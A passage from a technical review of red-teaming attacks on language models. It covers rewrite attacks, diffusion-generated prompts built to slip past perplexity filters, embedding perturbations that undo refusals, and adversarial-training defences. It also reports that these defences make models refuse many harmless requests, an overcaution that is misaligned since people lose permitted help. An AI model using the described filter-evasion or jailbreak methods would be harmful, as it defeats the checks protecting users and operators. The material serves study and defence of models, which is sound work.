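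Errors on that scale could change the conclusions. If a third of SECA's successes on Llama 3.1 8B relied on invalid rewrites, discarding them would lower its success rate from 81% to 54%, below the 64% for unchanged questions.

The true rate could be worse than the sample implies, because the search tends to select rewrites that the checker wrongly accepts. It selects for rewrites that make a particular wrong answer more likely, and a very effective way to do that is to change the question so that the answer becomes correct. However, SECA has a second safeguard: an attack counts only if GPT-4.1, given the rewritten question, also judges the target's explanation to be a hallucination. If the equation became 24 = 3p and the target answered 8, GPT-4.1 should find nothing wrong, and the attack wouldn't count. The estimate of 54% is therefore probably too pessimistic, but the safeguard doesn't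 help when the rewrite is ambiguous or when the target also gets the changed question wrong.

Sharma and colleagues ran a larger human check on 150 randomly chosen examples. Their two annotators confirmed 82% and 89% of the rewrites that the judging model had labeled equivalent. The model also missed 12% and 19% of the rewrites that the annotators considered equivalent.

The annotators also disagreed with each other. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement. The two people reached 0.79 on whether a response was a hallucination, but only 0.63 on whether two questions were equivalent. On equivalence, the model scored 0.68 with one person and 0.64 with the other, so it agreed with them about as much as they agreed with each other. A better model might not help much, because people don't fully agree on when two questions are the same.

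Some of the attacks that Sharma and colleagues print as examples show that a rewrite can get through even when it garbles or changes the original question. One question asked for the total number of shares of common stock on a certain date. GCG changed this to the total number "per share", and the target replied that it couldn't answer, which is a sensible response to a garbled question. In another example, PAIR replaced a question about the best description of a disease that kills Tasmanian devils with a different one, about how to classify an organism that spreads by contact and causes tumours.

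A person can spot both problems in seconds. The samples in these studies contain at most a few hundred questions per target, so a person could read every successful rewrite. For larger tests, a tester could at least confirm the successes with a second checking model that wasn't used in the search, since the search can't have selected rewrites that exploit that model's particular mistakes.

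## How can the resulting prompts be made to read naturally?

A tester can get more natural prompts by using a model trained on real text to write them, instead of matching each vector to the nearest token. When researchers tried this on two attacks that had produced gibberish, the prompts became rough English. But a simple filter still caught most of the new prompts tested, and the method had no way to keep them on a chosen topic.

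### Do errors in a prompt matter?

Nöther and colleagues argue that a model's safety precautions should withstand the typos, grammatical mistakes and unrelated words in DART's prompts. This is convincing for typos, which users often make, but less so for unrelated words, which few people would type by accident.

They also concede that failures on correct sentences might be easier to interpret. If a prompt contains a stray word and breaks off halfway, a developer can't easily tell whether the model mishandled the topic or reacted badly to broken text.

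Errors in a prompt can also reveal an attack. Some systems screen prompts before the model receives them, and if the screening would have blocked a prompt, the model's failure on it isn't a failure of the whole system.

### Perplexity per token and per character

One way to screen prompts is to measure their perplexity. A language model goes through the text from left to right and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole text, p. For a text of n tokens and N characters:

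perplexity per token = (1/p)^(1/n)

perplexity per character = (1/p)^(1/N)

Suppose a text of 16 characters has four tokens, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product, p, is 1/256, so the perplexity per token is 256^(1/4) = 4, the same as if each token were chosen from four equally likely ones. The perplexity per character is 256^(1/16), or about 1.41.

Perplexity per token can be misleading for unusual scripts. A tokenizer often has a single token for a common English word but may split one rare character into several tokens, of which only the first is hard to predict. Suppose the model gives a probability of 1/1,000 both to an eight-letter English word that is one token and to a rare character that takes up three. The word has a perplexity per token of 1,000, while the character has only 1,000^(1/3) = 10. Perplexity per character reverses the order, at about 2.4 for the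 word and 1,000 for the rare character.

*Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* shows the same reversal in a comparison of gibberish in mixed scripts with rough English. Depending on the target, the median perplexity per token was 40 to 65 for the gibberish and 95 to 286 for the English, so the gibberish looked more fluent. Under the same scoring model, the perplexity per character was 3,000 to 100,000 for the gibberish and 3.1 to 4.8 for the English. For one target, the typical gibberish prompt had 40 characters but took up 118 tokens.

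The per-character figure is also biased, because Chinese and Korean fit more information into each character than English does. Ordinary text in those languages should therefore score higher, and a filter calibrated mainly on English could flag it.

### A fluent prompt can still be the wrong prompt

A perplexity limit could accept a change that reverses a sentence's meaning and reject a typo that preserves it. Changing "safe" to "unsafe" leaves the sentence fluent, while misspelling "safe" as "saffe" makes the text harder to predict.

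Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, not what it means. Translations and paraphrases can have the same meaning and still get different perplexity scores (Poelman and de Lhoneux, 2026).

A prompt can also be fluent but unrelated to the reference prompt. *LARGO* (Li, Wang and Mao, 2025) describes an attack in which a model turns its own optimised vectors into readable text, and the fluent result is often unrelated to the request. A tester who wants natural prompts near a reference prompt therefore has to check fluency and meaning separately.

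### What perplexity filters catch

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested an early perplexity filter. The filter was meant to detect gibberish rather than harm, so they set its threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, all of which passed. It caught nearly every prompt containing a string of tokens optimised by GCG, the attack that swaps individual tokens.

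They also tested a version that scores a prompt in windows of ten tokens, because a long stretch of normal text can hide a short stretch of gibberish. Suppose a prompt has 90 tokens with a perplexity of 10, followed by 10 tokens with a perplexity of 10,000. The perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 20, but the last window has a perplexity of 10,000.

Averaged over five models, the whole-prompt filter wrongly flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions and the windowed filter about 9%. Jain and colleagues considered rejecting that many real requests untenable, and suggested using the filter to decide which prompts need further checks.

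An attacker who knows about the filter can search for text that has low perplexity and also elicits a harmful response. When Jain and colleagues added the low-perplexity aim to GCG, its success rate soon fell below that of the harmful requests alone. GCG's token swaps couldn't achieve both aims, which is a good reason to change how an attack produces its text instead of just penalising gibberish.

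*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report on Google's model, also found that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against unreadable attacks but poorly against readable ones. It warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity and could cause many false alarms. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) ran a filter on fluent prompts written to get around safety training, and it flagged none of them in 3,000 test records.

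### How random vectors become gibberish

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkTrap*, searched for prompts that make a model produce an extremely long response. Such responses waste computing power and can slow down a service for other users. Like DART, the attack only needs black-box access, but it starts from random numbers instead of a reference prompt:

1. The program draws a short vector, z, from a normal (Gaussian) distribution.
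2. It multiplies z by a fixed matrix of random numbers, A. The result, Az, contains one full-sized vector for each position in the prompt.
3. It replaces each of these vectors with the nearest token embedding from a publicly available model, called the surrogate.
4. The target responds to the resulting text, and the length of the response is the score.
5. An evolutionary search shifts the distribution towards the vectors that led to the longest responses, and the program draws again.

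ThinkTrap's search is manageable because the short vector has only 20 numbers, whereas the full vectors for a 100-token prompt can contain more than 400,000. Because A never changes, the same z always gives the same prompt, so the search can use earlier results to find vectors that work.

The random mapping (steps 2 and 3) does not account for how words normally follow one another. The matrix scatters vectors around the embedding space without regard to language, and the program then picks each position's token separately.

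Making the random vectors resemble real token embeddings doesn't fix this. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RareTrap, a related method that estimates how likely overlong responses are. RareTrap centres its random vectors on the average token embedding and matches their spread to that of the real embeddings. Its prompts consisted almost entirely of rare single characters from several scripts, while ThinkTrap's were mostly pieces of common words. This may be because the embeddings of rare tokens lie near the average, since training has hardly moved them.

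### How a diffusion model turns noise into text

*Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* replaces steps 2 and 3 with a diffusion language model and leaves the rest of the search unchanged. This is a complete diffusion model that generates text from noise, whereas DART borrows only the idea of predicting noise.

Guo, Zhao and colleagues trained the model, Cola DLM, in two stages (*Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model*, 2026). In the first stage, an autoencoder learned to turn text into vectors and back. It represents each token as a vector of 16 numbers, which can also carry information about the earlier text. In the second stage, another network learned to move random noise, step by step, to where the vectors of real text lie, while the autoencoder kept training.

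To write a prompt, the model works through these steps:

1. It takes a block of Gaussian noise with 16 numbers for each of 16 positions.
2. The network calculates which way every number in the block should move, and the program moves them all a short distance.
3. The program repeats this until it has taken 16 steps. If a number has to go from 1.0 to −0.6, for instance, equal steps of 0.1 would take it there, but the network recalculates the direction each time.
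4. If the prompt needs another block, the model starts again with new noise and takes the finished blocks into account.
5. The autoencoder's decoder turns the finished vectors into tokens.

The network adjusts all the positions in a block together, so each one can depend on the others, whereas nearest-token decoding handles each position separately. The decoder has also learned from real text, so it isn't limited to looking up the closest entry in a table.

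Cola DLM fits easily into the older attacks because it already starts from Gaussian noise. It normally draws that noise itself, but here the search supplies it. The researchers fixed the model's settings and had it always choose the most likely token, so the same noise always gives the same prompt. The target can stay a black box because Cola DLM needs no information about it.

The main drawback is a larger search space. For a 15-token prompt, the noise has 15 × 16 = 240 numbers, 12 times as many as the short vector in ThinkTrap.

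### Does the search still work?

The researchers ran ThinkTrap with both mappings on three reasoning models. Each run could use up to 300,000 output tokens from the target, with at most 4,096 per response. They repeated every run three times, and the table shows the medians. Perplexity is calculated per character for the 12 prompts that drew the longest responses in each run. The last column compares the first five rounds of the search with the last five.

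| Target and mapping | Perplexity | Longest response | Average response, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, random | 27.5 | 4,096 | 721 to 812 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, diffusion | 4.3 | 4,096 | 842 to 1,043 |
| Qwen3-14B, random | 19.7 | 1,772 | 600 to 729 |
| Qwen3-14B, diffusion | 5.4 | 2,232 | 751 to 862 |
| Phi-4-reasoning, random | 22.7 | 3,396 | 1,681 to 1,547 |
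| Phi-4-reasoning, diffusion | 4.4 | 4,038 | 1,915 to 1,837 |

Perplexity fell from 20–28 to 4.3–5.4. Across all repeats, even the worst diffusion run (11.3) scored lower than the best random one (14.7).

The diffusion mapping's longest responses were at least as long as the random mapping's on every target because the diffusion prompts produced longer responses from the start. The gains during the search varied too much to show that it worked better with either mapping. On Phi-4-reasoning, neither search increased the average response length.

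Comparing each search with the same number of prompts drawn at random from Cola DLM would have helped. Without this comparison, it is hard to know how much the search contributed to the longest responses, because several hundred random prompts will produce a few long responses by luck.

The mapping accounted for 3% to 11% of the total computation. The share was lowest for Phi-4-reasoning, which wrote the longest responses, and highest for the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the smallest target. The share would be larger in tests with shorter responses. In a separate timing test with 47-token prompts, writing a batch of prompts took less time than the DeepSeek model took to generate the first 256 tokens of its responses. If responses stopped at 256 tokens, the mapping could take up nearly half the running time.

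### Do the new prompts get past a filter?

The filter test used prompts from RareTrap, not ThinkTrap, and only those that had drawn a response of at least 20,000 tokens. The researchers set a per-character perplexity filter to flag either 1% or 5% of 735 real user prompts, and then ran it on the attack prompts:

| Prompts | Number | Median perplexity per character | Flagged at the 1% setting | Flagged at the 5% setting |
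|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 735 | 1.9 | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| Random mapping | 805 | 38,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Diffusion mapping | 293 | 3.6 | 67.9% | 94.2% |

At the stricter setting for false alarms, about a third of the diffusion prompts went undetected, compared with none of the random ones. This helps the attacker, but the diffusion prompts are still easy to tell apart from real ones.

The perplexities of 3.6 and 1.9 are per character, so the small gap between them compounds over the length of a prompt. The diffusion prompts had around 200 characters. At that length, the scoring model would assign about 10^55 times less probability to a text with a perplexity of 3.6 than to one with a perplexity of 1.9.

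A filter with these detection rates could still be impractical on its own. Suppose 100 of 100,000 incoming prompts are diffusion attacks. At a 1% false-positive rate, the filter would catch about 68 of them but also flag about 1,000 real prompts. The real prompts in the test were also chosen to be about as long, in words, as the diffusion model's. A service that receives a lot of code or many languages might need a higher threshold, which would let more attacks through.

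These percentages may not apply to ThinkTrap. Its random prompts had perplexities in the twenties rather than the tens of thousands, and its prompts were much shorter than RareTrap's diffusion prompts. Short texts tend to have higher perplexity per character because the model has little context for predicting the first few words.

### Low perplexity doesn't mean that a prompt reads well

*Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* measures naturalness only by perplexity and acknowledges that people weren't asked to judge the prompts. It describes the successful RareTrap prompts as short English requests with invented product names and unfinished sentences, but hardly any of the nine it prints ask for anything. Most look like fragments of web pages, including a courtroom scene and a list of near-identical web addresses.

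Repetition can also lower perplexity, because a model predicts a phrase more easily once it has already appeared. The researchers found that on four of six targets, the successful diffusion prompts had lower perplexity than the ones the search started from, and concluded that the search tends to select more natural prompts. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, the median per-token perplexity fell from 219 to 110, but the example printed for that model repeats the same few odd phrases several times. Some of the drop may therefore reflect repetition rather than more natural wording.

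Human ratings would help settle this. Yuan and colleagues had people rate the grammar and fluency of their rewritten film reviews, but there are no comparable ratings for the diffusion prompts.

### The missing reference prompt

The diffusion mapping doesn't keep prompts near a reference prompt. The researchers gave Cola DLM only a marker for the start of a document, so it could write about anything. A developer testing how a model handles questions about medicines, for example, would have to wait for the search to come across that topic. The test also covered only overlong responses, so it doesn't show whether the method can find harmful ones.

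Cola DLM may make it possible to use a reference prompt again. To calculate how likely a text is, Guo and colleagues already encode it as vectors and run the model's noise-to-text process in reverse to turn these into noise. A tester could do the same with a reference prompt, shift the resulting noise by a limited amount and generate a new prompt from it. Zhao and colleagues searched around a given sentence in much the same way in 2017, with a weaker text generator.

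This might not preserve the request. Two nearby noise vectors could still lead to different sentences, because the model was trained to produce plausible text, not paraphrases. The tester would still have to check the meaning of every finished prompt, as with SECA's rewrites. SECA gets fluent prompts more simply, by using a language model to reword the original question.

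## What do perturbations that are never decoded show?

Anyone who controls a model's input layer can skip the decoder and give the model the shifted token embeddings directly. Unrestricted attacks of this kind nearly always succeed, even against models trained to resist them. Users of a chat service can only type, so the attacks are mainly relevant to people who download open-weight models and to developers who test their own. Developers also train models on shifted vectors, which protects against some text attacks but makes the models refuse more harmless requests.

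In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) argued for studying these attacks because someone misusing a downloaded model can give it vectors that don't match any token in its vocabulary. Most research at the time assumed that attackers could only send text. They left each harmful request unchanged and added optimised vectors after it. They set no limit on the vectors' size because they wanted to see the model's worst behaviour. When they fitted the vectors to one request at a time, the attack got past the refusal at least once for more than 99% of requests on every model.

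They also used the attack on models that were supposed to have forgotten specific information, such as a version of Llama 2 trained to forget Harry Potter. The attack extracted considerably more of that information than direct questions. An optimised vector could in principle contain the answer itself, so they optimised it only towards an agreeable opening that didn't include the answer. Sampling many responses without any attack also worked surprisingly well, which suggests that some of the knowledge was still fairly easy to recover.

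Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues found in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (2026) that even random perturbations can undo refusals in open-weight models.

### Finding the worst shift

With a budget, the attacker looks for the shifts that solve the following problem:

maximise log P(y | E(x) + δ) subject to ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every token i

Here x is a harmful request, E(x) is its sequence of token embeddings, δᵢ is the shift of token i, and y is a harmful response chosen in advance. Researchers call this optimization problem the inner problem because adversarial training nests it inside a second one.

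The usual method is projected gradient descent. The program takes a step in the direction that raises the score fastest. If the total shift is now longer than ε, the program shortens it to exactly ε, which is the projection. It then recalculates the gradient at the new position and repeats. (The name comes from minimising a loss, which here is the negative of the score.)

Suppose a token has a two-dimensional embedding, the budget is 0.4 and each step has length 0.3:

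1. The gradient points to the right, so the shift becomes (0.3, 0). This is within the budget.
2. The gradient still points to the right. The shift becomes (0.6, 0), which is too long, so the program shortens it to (0.4, 0).
3. At this point the gradient points straight up. The shift becomes (0.4, 0.3), which has length 0.5. Multiplying it by 0.4/0.5 gives (0.32, 0.24), which has length 0.4.

A single step of the full allowed size would have ended at (0.4, 0) and missed the gain from moving up. In a real prompt, the program shifts and projects each token's vector separately. It finds a bad shift, but not necessarily the worst one, because the search can get stuck.

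### Why distance is a poor measure of strength

Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, had trouble limiting such attacks when they tested their own defence, LIRA. LIRA trains a model so that its internal vectors for a disguised harmful request resemble those for a plain one, which the model already refuses. A stronger version, AdLIRA, alternates between training the early layers to bring the harmful response back and training the middle layers to suppress it.

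Easley and Farquhar needed attacks of adjustable strength to compare defences, because unrestricted embedding attacks "essentially always succeed against all methods". A distance limit, the obvious way to adjust strength, had little room to separate strong attacks from weak ones, because even successful unrestricted attacks hardly moved the embeddings. The cosine similarity between the perturbed and original vectors was very close to 1, and so was the ratio of their lengths.

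They therefore limited how many entries of each token's vector the attacker could change, with limits ranging from 1/32 of the entries to all of them. They also made the attack ignore very small gradient entries, which prevents fine adjustments. Both rules limit how much information the attacker can put into the prompt, rather than how far the prompt moves.

An attacker who controls more entries can gain more from a shift of the same length. For a small shift of length ε, the largest possible gain in the score is roughly ε × ‖g‖, where g is the part of the gradient that the attacker can use. Gemma 2 9B, one of the models tested, has 3,584 entries per token. If the gradient is equally large in all of them, an attacker who controls 112 entries (1/32) can use only √(112/3,584), or about 18%, of its length. An attacker who controls all of them can then gain more than five times as much. Each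 entry may also change very little, since a shift of length 0.1 spread evenly over 3,584 entries changes each one by less than 0.002.

These are the success rates on Gemma 2 9B when the attacker controlled every entry but still couldn't make fine adjustments. The last column shows PEZ, an attack that rounds its vectors to the nearest tokens at every step and so produces real text:

| Defence | Embedding attack | PEZ (text) |
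|---|---|---|
| Standard safety training | 95.3% | 57.1% |
| Circuit breakers | 93.7% | 22.2% |
| LIRA | 75.0% | 19.0% |
| AdLIRA | 49.2% | 1.5% |

Circuit breakers are an earlier defence that trains the internal vectors of harmful requests to point away from their original direction. AdLIRA, at 49.2%, did better than the other defences under these rules, but this doesn't show that it stops half of all embedding attacks, because every defence failed when fine adjustments were allowed. AdLIRA blocked nearly all the text attacks, although PEZ could add 60 tokens and had ten tries per request. Differences in grading may explain a little of the gap between the two columns, since people judged the PEZ responses and a language model judged the others.

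Easley and Farquhar give another reason to distrust distance. They trained models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt sets off. In these models, the internal vectors for completely different behaviours could have a cosine similarity above 0.99, while those for identical behaviours, with and without the trigger, could have a similarity near 0 or −1. The training deliberately encouraged such patterns, so the result shows that similarity can be misleading, but not that it usually is.

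Distance remains useful when everything else stays fixed. For the same model and access, a larger distance budget can't weaken the best attack, because it still allows every shift that the smaller budget allows. But two attacks that move a prompt's embeddings equally far can differ greatly in strength if one can choose its direction more freely.

### Training a model on shifted vectors

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, applied continuous adversarial training to chat models. For each harmful request in the training data, their program solves the inner problem against the current model and gets a shift, δ*. It then works on the outer problem, which is to adjust the model's weights so as to minimise this loss:

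loss = −log P(safe response | E(x) + δ*) + log P(harmful response | E(x) + δ*) − log P(good answer | ordinary prompt)

The first two terms make the safe response more likely and the harmful one less likely despite the shift. Suppose the safe response has a probability of 0.2 and the harmful one 0.4. The two terms then sum to log(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.69. If training changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.1, the sum falls to about −1.79. The third term rewards good answers to ordinary prompts. Without it, the model could lower the loss by refusing everything. CAPO, a second version of the method, replaces this term with a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so it needs no ordinary prompts.

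The advantage of using vectors is speed, which matters because the program has to keep finding new attacks as the model changes. Each vector attack takes 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for a text attack by GCG, the token-swapping method. Xhonneux and colleagues put the saving over a whole training run at a factor of at least 299, compared with R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG's text attacks.

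The perturbation budgets were between 5% and 10% of the average length of a token embedding. With shifts this small, nearest-token decoding would probably return the original prompt almost every time. So the model is trained on many versions of a request that would probably decode to the same text, and it isn't obvious why this should help against a differently worded attack.

The training still made all the models more resistant to text attacks on average, and the CAPO version of Phi-3-mini, a small model, resisted every attack in the main tests. Fine-tuning another model the same way but without the shifts didn't improve its robustness, so the shifts must have caused the improvement.

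They also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under vector attacks and its loss under GCG, and concluded that robustness tests could use vector attacks in place of text attacks, which take more compute. But the reported p-value of 0.0075 is what you would expect from a correlation this high with only four data points, all versions of one model, Gemma. The correlation also covers only GCG, which turned out to be the easier kind of text attack to resist.

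### Which text attacks it stops

*MixAT* (2025) tested continuous adversarial training against a wider range of attacks. It also proposed a mixed method, which first rewords a harmful request in a persuasive style and then shifts the vectors of the reworded request. The table shows the attack success rates for GCG, PAIR (in which one language model keeps rewording the request) and all the attacks combined, counting a success if any one of them works. The last column shows the share of harmless requests that the model answered, out of 250 from XSTest, a set designed to reveal excessive refusals.

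| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 85.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| | Continuous | 12.5% | 55.0% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| | Mixed | 12.5% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 70.0% | 82.5% | 100% | 99.2% |
| | Continuous | 5.0% | 72.5% | 92.5% | 52.4% |
| | Mixed | 5.0% | 7.5% | 15.0% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
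| | Continuous | 12.5% | 65.0% | 82.5% | 42.0% |
| | Mixed | 7.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 47.2% |

Continuous training stopped most GCG attacks but left the models vulnerable to PAIR, whose success rate on Llama 3 8B rose from 67.5% to 70%. This is probably because GCG adds tokens to the harmful request but leaves the request itself in place, so the model still receives the vectors it trained on, while PAIR replaces the request with different words.

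Training on rewordings alone also left the model vulnerable. On Zephyr it cut PAIR's success rate to 15%, but GCG still succeeded on 55% of requests, and at least one attack succeeded on 77.5%. The two kinds of training seem to protect against different attacks. The mixed method took 4 hours, compared with 6 hours 40 minutes for continuous training on the same GPUs, because it used fewer training steps.

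These percentages come from 40 harmful requests, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points. Details of the set-up can change the results by more than that. In the tests by Xhonneux and colleagues, PAIR succeeded on 40% of requests against the R2D2 version of Zephyr and 10% against the continuous version. *MixAT* tested published versions of both and found almost the reverse, 7.5% and 42.5%. The difference may come from the chat template, the markers that separate the user's message from the model's response. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that R2D2's robustness depended heavily on whether the template was present.

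Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, point out that simple rewordings, such as putting a request in the past tense or translating it into another language, can still defeat adversarially trained models. They attribute this to training sets that cover too few of the ways people might phrase a request. To address it, they generate more varied prompts with a diffusion language model and apply continuous adversarial training to those prompts, which they report makes models substantially more robust than earlier methods do.

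Training on text attacks has also become more practical. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or website that an AI agent reads. For each training example, they ran a PAIR-based search and kept the best of 240 attempts. In a test that allowed 800 attempts per task, the attack success rate was 8.8%, compared with 78.8% for an earlier defence. The model showed no noticeable loss of usefulness on nine benchmarks. Part of the gain in robustness came from a better loss function rather than stronger attacks. The researchers published the attacks, so other developers can train on them without repeating the search.

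### What the model loses

The main harm from continuous training is that models refuse more harmless requests. All three models in the table answered about half of these requests or fewer after the training. Scores on standard knowledge tests barely change. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, Qwen2.5-32B dropped only from 81.1% to 79.7%. Xhonneux and colleagues explain that such tests usually leave out the chat template, so a model can refuse most requests in conversation and still score well.

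They also noticed that their models and R2D2 tended to refuse requests phrased as commands and accept the same ones phrased as polite questions, whether or not the request was harmful. R2D2, for example, refused "Tell me a story" but would tell one if asked "Could you please tell me a story?" The harmful requests in the training data were mostly commands, beginning with phrases such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions", so to some extent the models had learned to recognise a style of request rather than harm.

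The quality of the remaining answers can also fall, by an amount that depends heavily on the model. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, a language model compared each model's answers with those of an older reference model. Mistral-7B's answers won 91% of these comparisons before continuous adversarial training and 16% afterwards, while GCG's success rate fell from 75% to 7%. Qwen2.5-7B's win rate fell only from 91% to 77%, but GCG still succeeded 21% of the time after training.

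WARDEN, a method from Zhang, Birrell and colleagues' *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), aims to get more from the training by concentrating on the examples the model handles worst. It weights each example in proportion to exp(loss/τ) and adjusts τ during training. If two examples have losses of 1 and 3, a τ of 1 gives the harder one 88% of the weight, and a τ of 10 gives it 55%. On Mistral-7B, WARDEN cut CAPO's average attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6% with similar usefulness. On Llama 3 8B, one version stopped every attack but answered only 65% of 40 simple, harmless requests. A second version kept usefulness close to that of ordinary continuous training but reduced the attack success rate only from 6.25% to 4.5%.

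### Why training on vectors might protect against text

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* gives the first theoretical explanation, using a much simpler model. Each prompt is a list of N solved examples followed by a question. Each example is a list of numbers, x, and its answer, y = w·x. The weights w are hidden and change from prompt to prompt, so the model must work out the rule from the examples.

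The model embeds each x by multiplying it by a matrix W. During training, an attacker shifts every embedded example by up to ε. In the test, the attacker instead changes the last M examples themselves, each by up to ρ, which stands in for adding hostile text to the end of a prompt. The paper proves that the error in this test is at most of the order of:

(1 + Mρ²/N²) × (σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ + …) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴), plus a constant

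The singular values of W, written σ₁, σ₂ and so on, measure how much W stretches its input in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. For a given W, a larger ε makes the fraction smaller, so training against longer shifts lowers the limit on the error.

Intuitively, any change to an example also changes its embedding, so a model that has learned to depend less on the exact embeddings also depends less on the exact examples. In the paper's solution for the trained model, ε adds a term that dampens the model's response to the examples, much like the penalties statisticians use to keep a fitted model from relying too heavily on its data.

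The size of ε matters only relative to the size of the embeddings. If W has two singular values, both equal to 1, raising ε from 0 to 1 lowers the fraction from 2 to 1. If both equal 2, the same change lowers it only from 2 to about 1.88.

I doubt that this fully explains the results on real models.

However, the theory leaves out the hardest part of the question, which is that someone attacking through text has to jump from one token to another. Its test attacker can change the inputs by any amount, however small. The result is also only an upper bound on the error, and a smaller bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

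The paper used the theory to design a new method, which adds a term that makes the singular values more equal. Vicuna-7B's win rate was 65% with the new method and 37% with ordinary continuous training, but Llama 3.1 8B's was 30% with the new method and 46% with the ordinary one. The new method also reduced the weight of the safety part of the loss from 0.5 to 0.1, which could by itself make a model more useful. Varying the weight of the new term had no consistent effect, so these experiments don't provide much support for the theory.

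### Most shifted vectors match no prompt

*MixAT* argues that most of the vectors used in continuous training don't correspond to any text. The model may be learning to resist inputs no user could send, and may refuse harmless requests more often as a result. Rounding to real tokens can also make a vector attack fail, as Zhang and colleagues found with their attack on reasoning models.

The force of the objection depends on how far the vectors can move. Every text prompt is also a sequence of token embeddings, so an attack with no limits could in principle reach any prompt of the same length. A model that withstood every such attack would withstand those prompts too. Easley and Farquhar use their embedding attack to estimate the most a text attacker could achieve. But the estimate is of little use when nearly every unrestricted attack succeeds. If the attacker can change only some of the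 vectors' entries, the estimate is no longer a strict upper limit, because replacing one token with another normally changes other entries too.

A small budget has the opposite problem. If each token can move by only 5% to 10% of the average embedding length, the original prompt is probably the only text within reach. Even perfect robustness to those shifts would not guarantee robustness to rewordings, which depends on how well the training generalises. The mixed method reduces this dependence by training on shifts around many reworded requests.

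## What do successful and failed perturbations reveal about a model?

A successful perturbation shows that a model gave at least one bad response to a prompt derived from the reference prompt, but not why. The topic may be a weak point, the rewritten prompt may have led the model to respond badly, or the classifier may have misjudged the response. A failed perturbation reveals even less, because the model may be safe or the search may have been too weak to find a bad response.

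### A map of weak topics

Nöther and colleagues used DART to find which topics Vicuna-7B handled worst. They took reference prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset that sorts prompts by the kind of harm they involve, and calculated the attack's success rate for each topic at a budget of 0.5.

The rewrites succeeded most often on controversial and adult topics, where Vicuna produced slurs, insults and sexually explicit text. They rarely succeeded on self-harm, privacy, or terrorism and organised crime. Success rates were also low for violence and for illegal or dangerous instructions, except on questions about non-violent unethical behaviour.

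A developer could use a map like this to decide which topics to address first. They might add safety training on adult topics, then train a new attacker against the updated model and compare the success rates by topic. They could also replace BeaverTails with prompts from their own product, such as questions customers ask a pharmacy's chatbot.

The published chart gives success rates only for the rewritten prompts, so a high rate could mean that Vicuna already failed on the original prompts in that category and that DART added little.

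### Other explanations for a success

In several of DART's published examples, the rewrite is far nastier than the original prompt. One user asked gpt2-alpaca about a named person. The rewrite, at a budget of 2, described violence against women and linked the person to it, and the model repeated the accusation as fact. Another user asked Llama how to get immigrant neighbours to stop cooking smelly food. The rewrite was an unpleasant passage about animals that didn't mention the neighbours, and Llama responded with a passage about filth. A third user asked Vicuna about escaping from prison. The rewrite described criminals, hell and vomiting horses, and Vicuna returned almost the same words.

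A model that repeats abuse has a flaw, but these examples don't show that Llama turns a question about neighbours into abuse. A developer who read only the original prompts would conclude that it does.

Another possible cause is that DART's rewrites tend to break off mid-sentence. All three of Llama's published responses to them begin with "nobody". One rewrite ends with a name followed by "is", and the response completes the sentence with "nobody's fool". Three examples are too few to be sure, but DART may have found a single trick that works on Llama whatever the topic. If so, more safety training on each topic would be the wrong remedy. A tester could check whether the unfinished endings matter by completing the last sentence of each rewrite and sending it to Llama again.

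The classifier may also react to offensive words rather than to harm. The manual check in the DART study covered only whether responses stayed on topic, not whether they were harmful. In one example, gpt2-alpaca was asked for an actor's home address and appeared to supply one. DART's rewrite of the prompt led instead to a story about an actor who kills his family. A toxicity classifier would probably rate the story as more toxic, although a real address could do more harm.

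The classifier could distort the audit's findings about which topics Vicuna handles worst. Vicuna looked weakest on topics where bad responses are full of slurs or explicit language. The classifier may miss other bad responses, such as a leaked address or politely worded harmful instructions. Vicuna may be safer on privacy and terrorism, but the audit could have produced similar results even if Vicuna were no safer on those topics.

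Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, measured how much the choice of judge matters. They applied eight automated judges to the same 1,040 responses, which two Llama models had given under attack by GCG, and one of the researchers labelled the responses by hand. These are the success rates according to the human and two of the judges:

| Judge | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
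|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |

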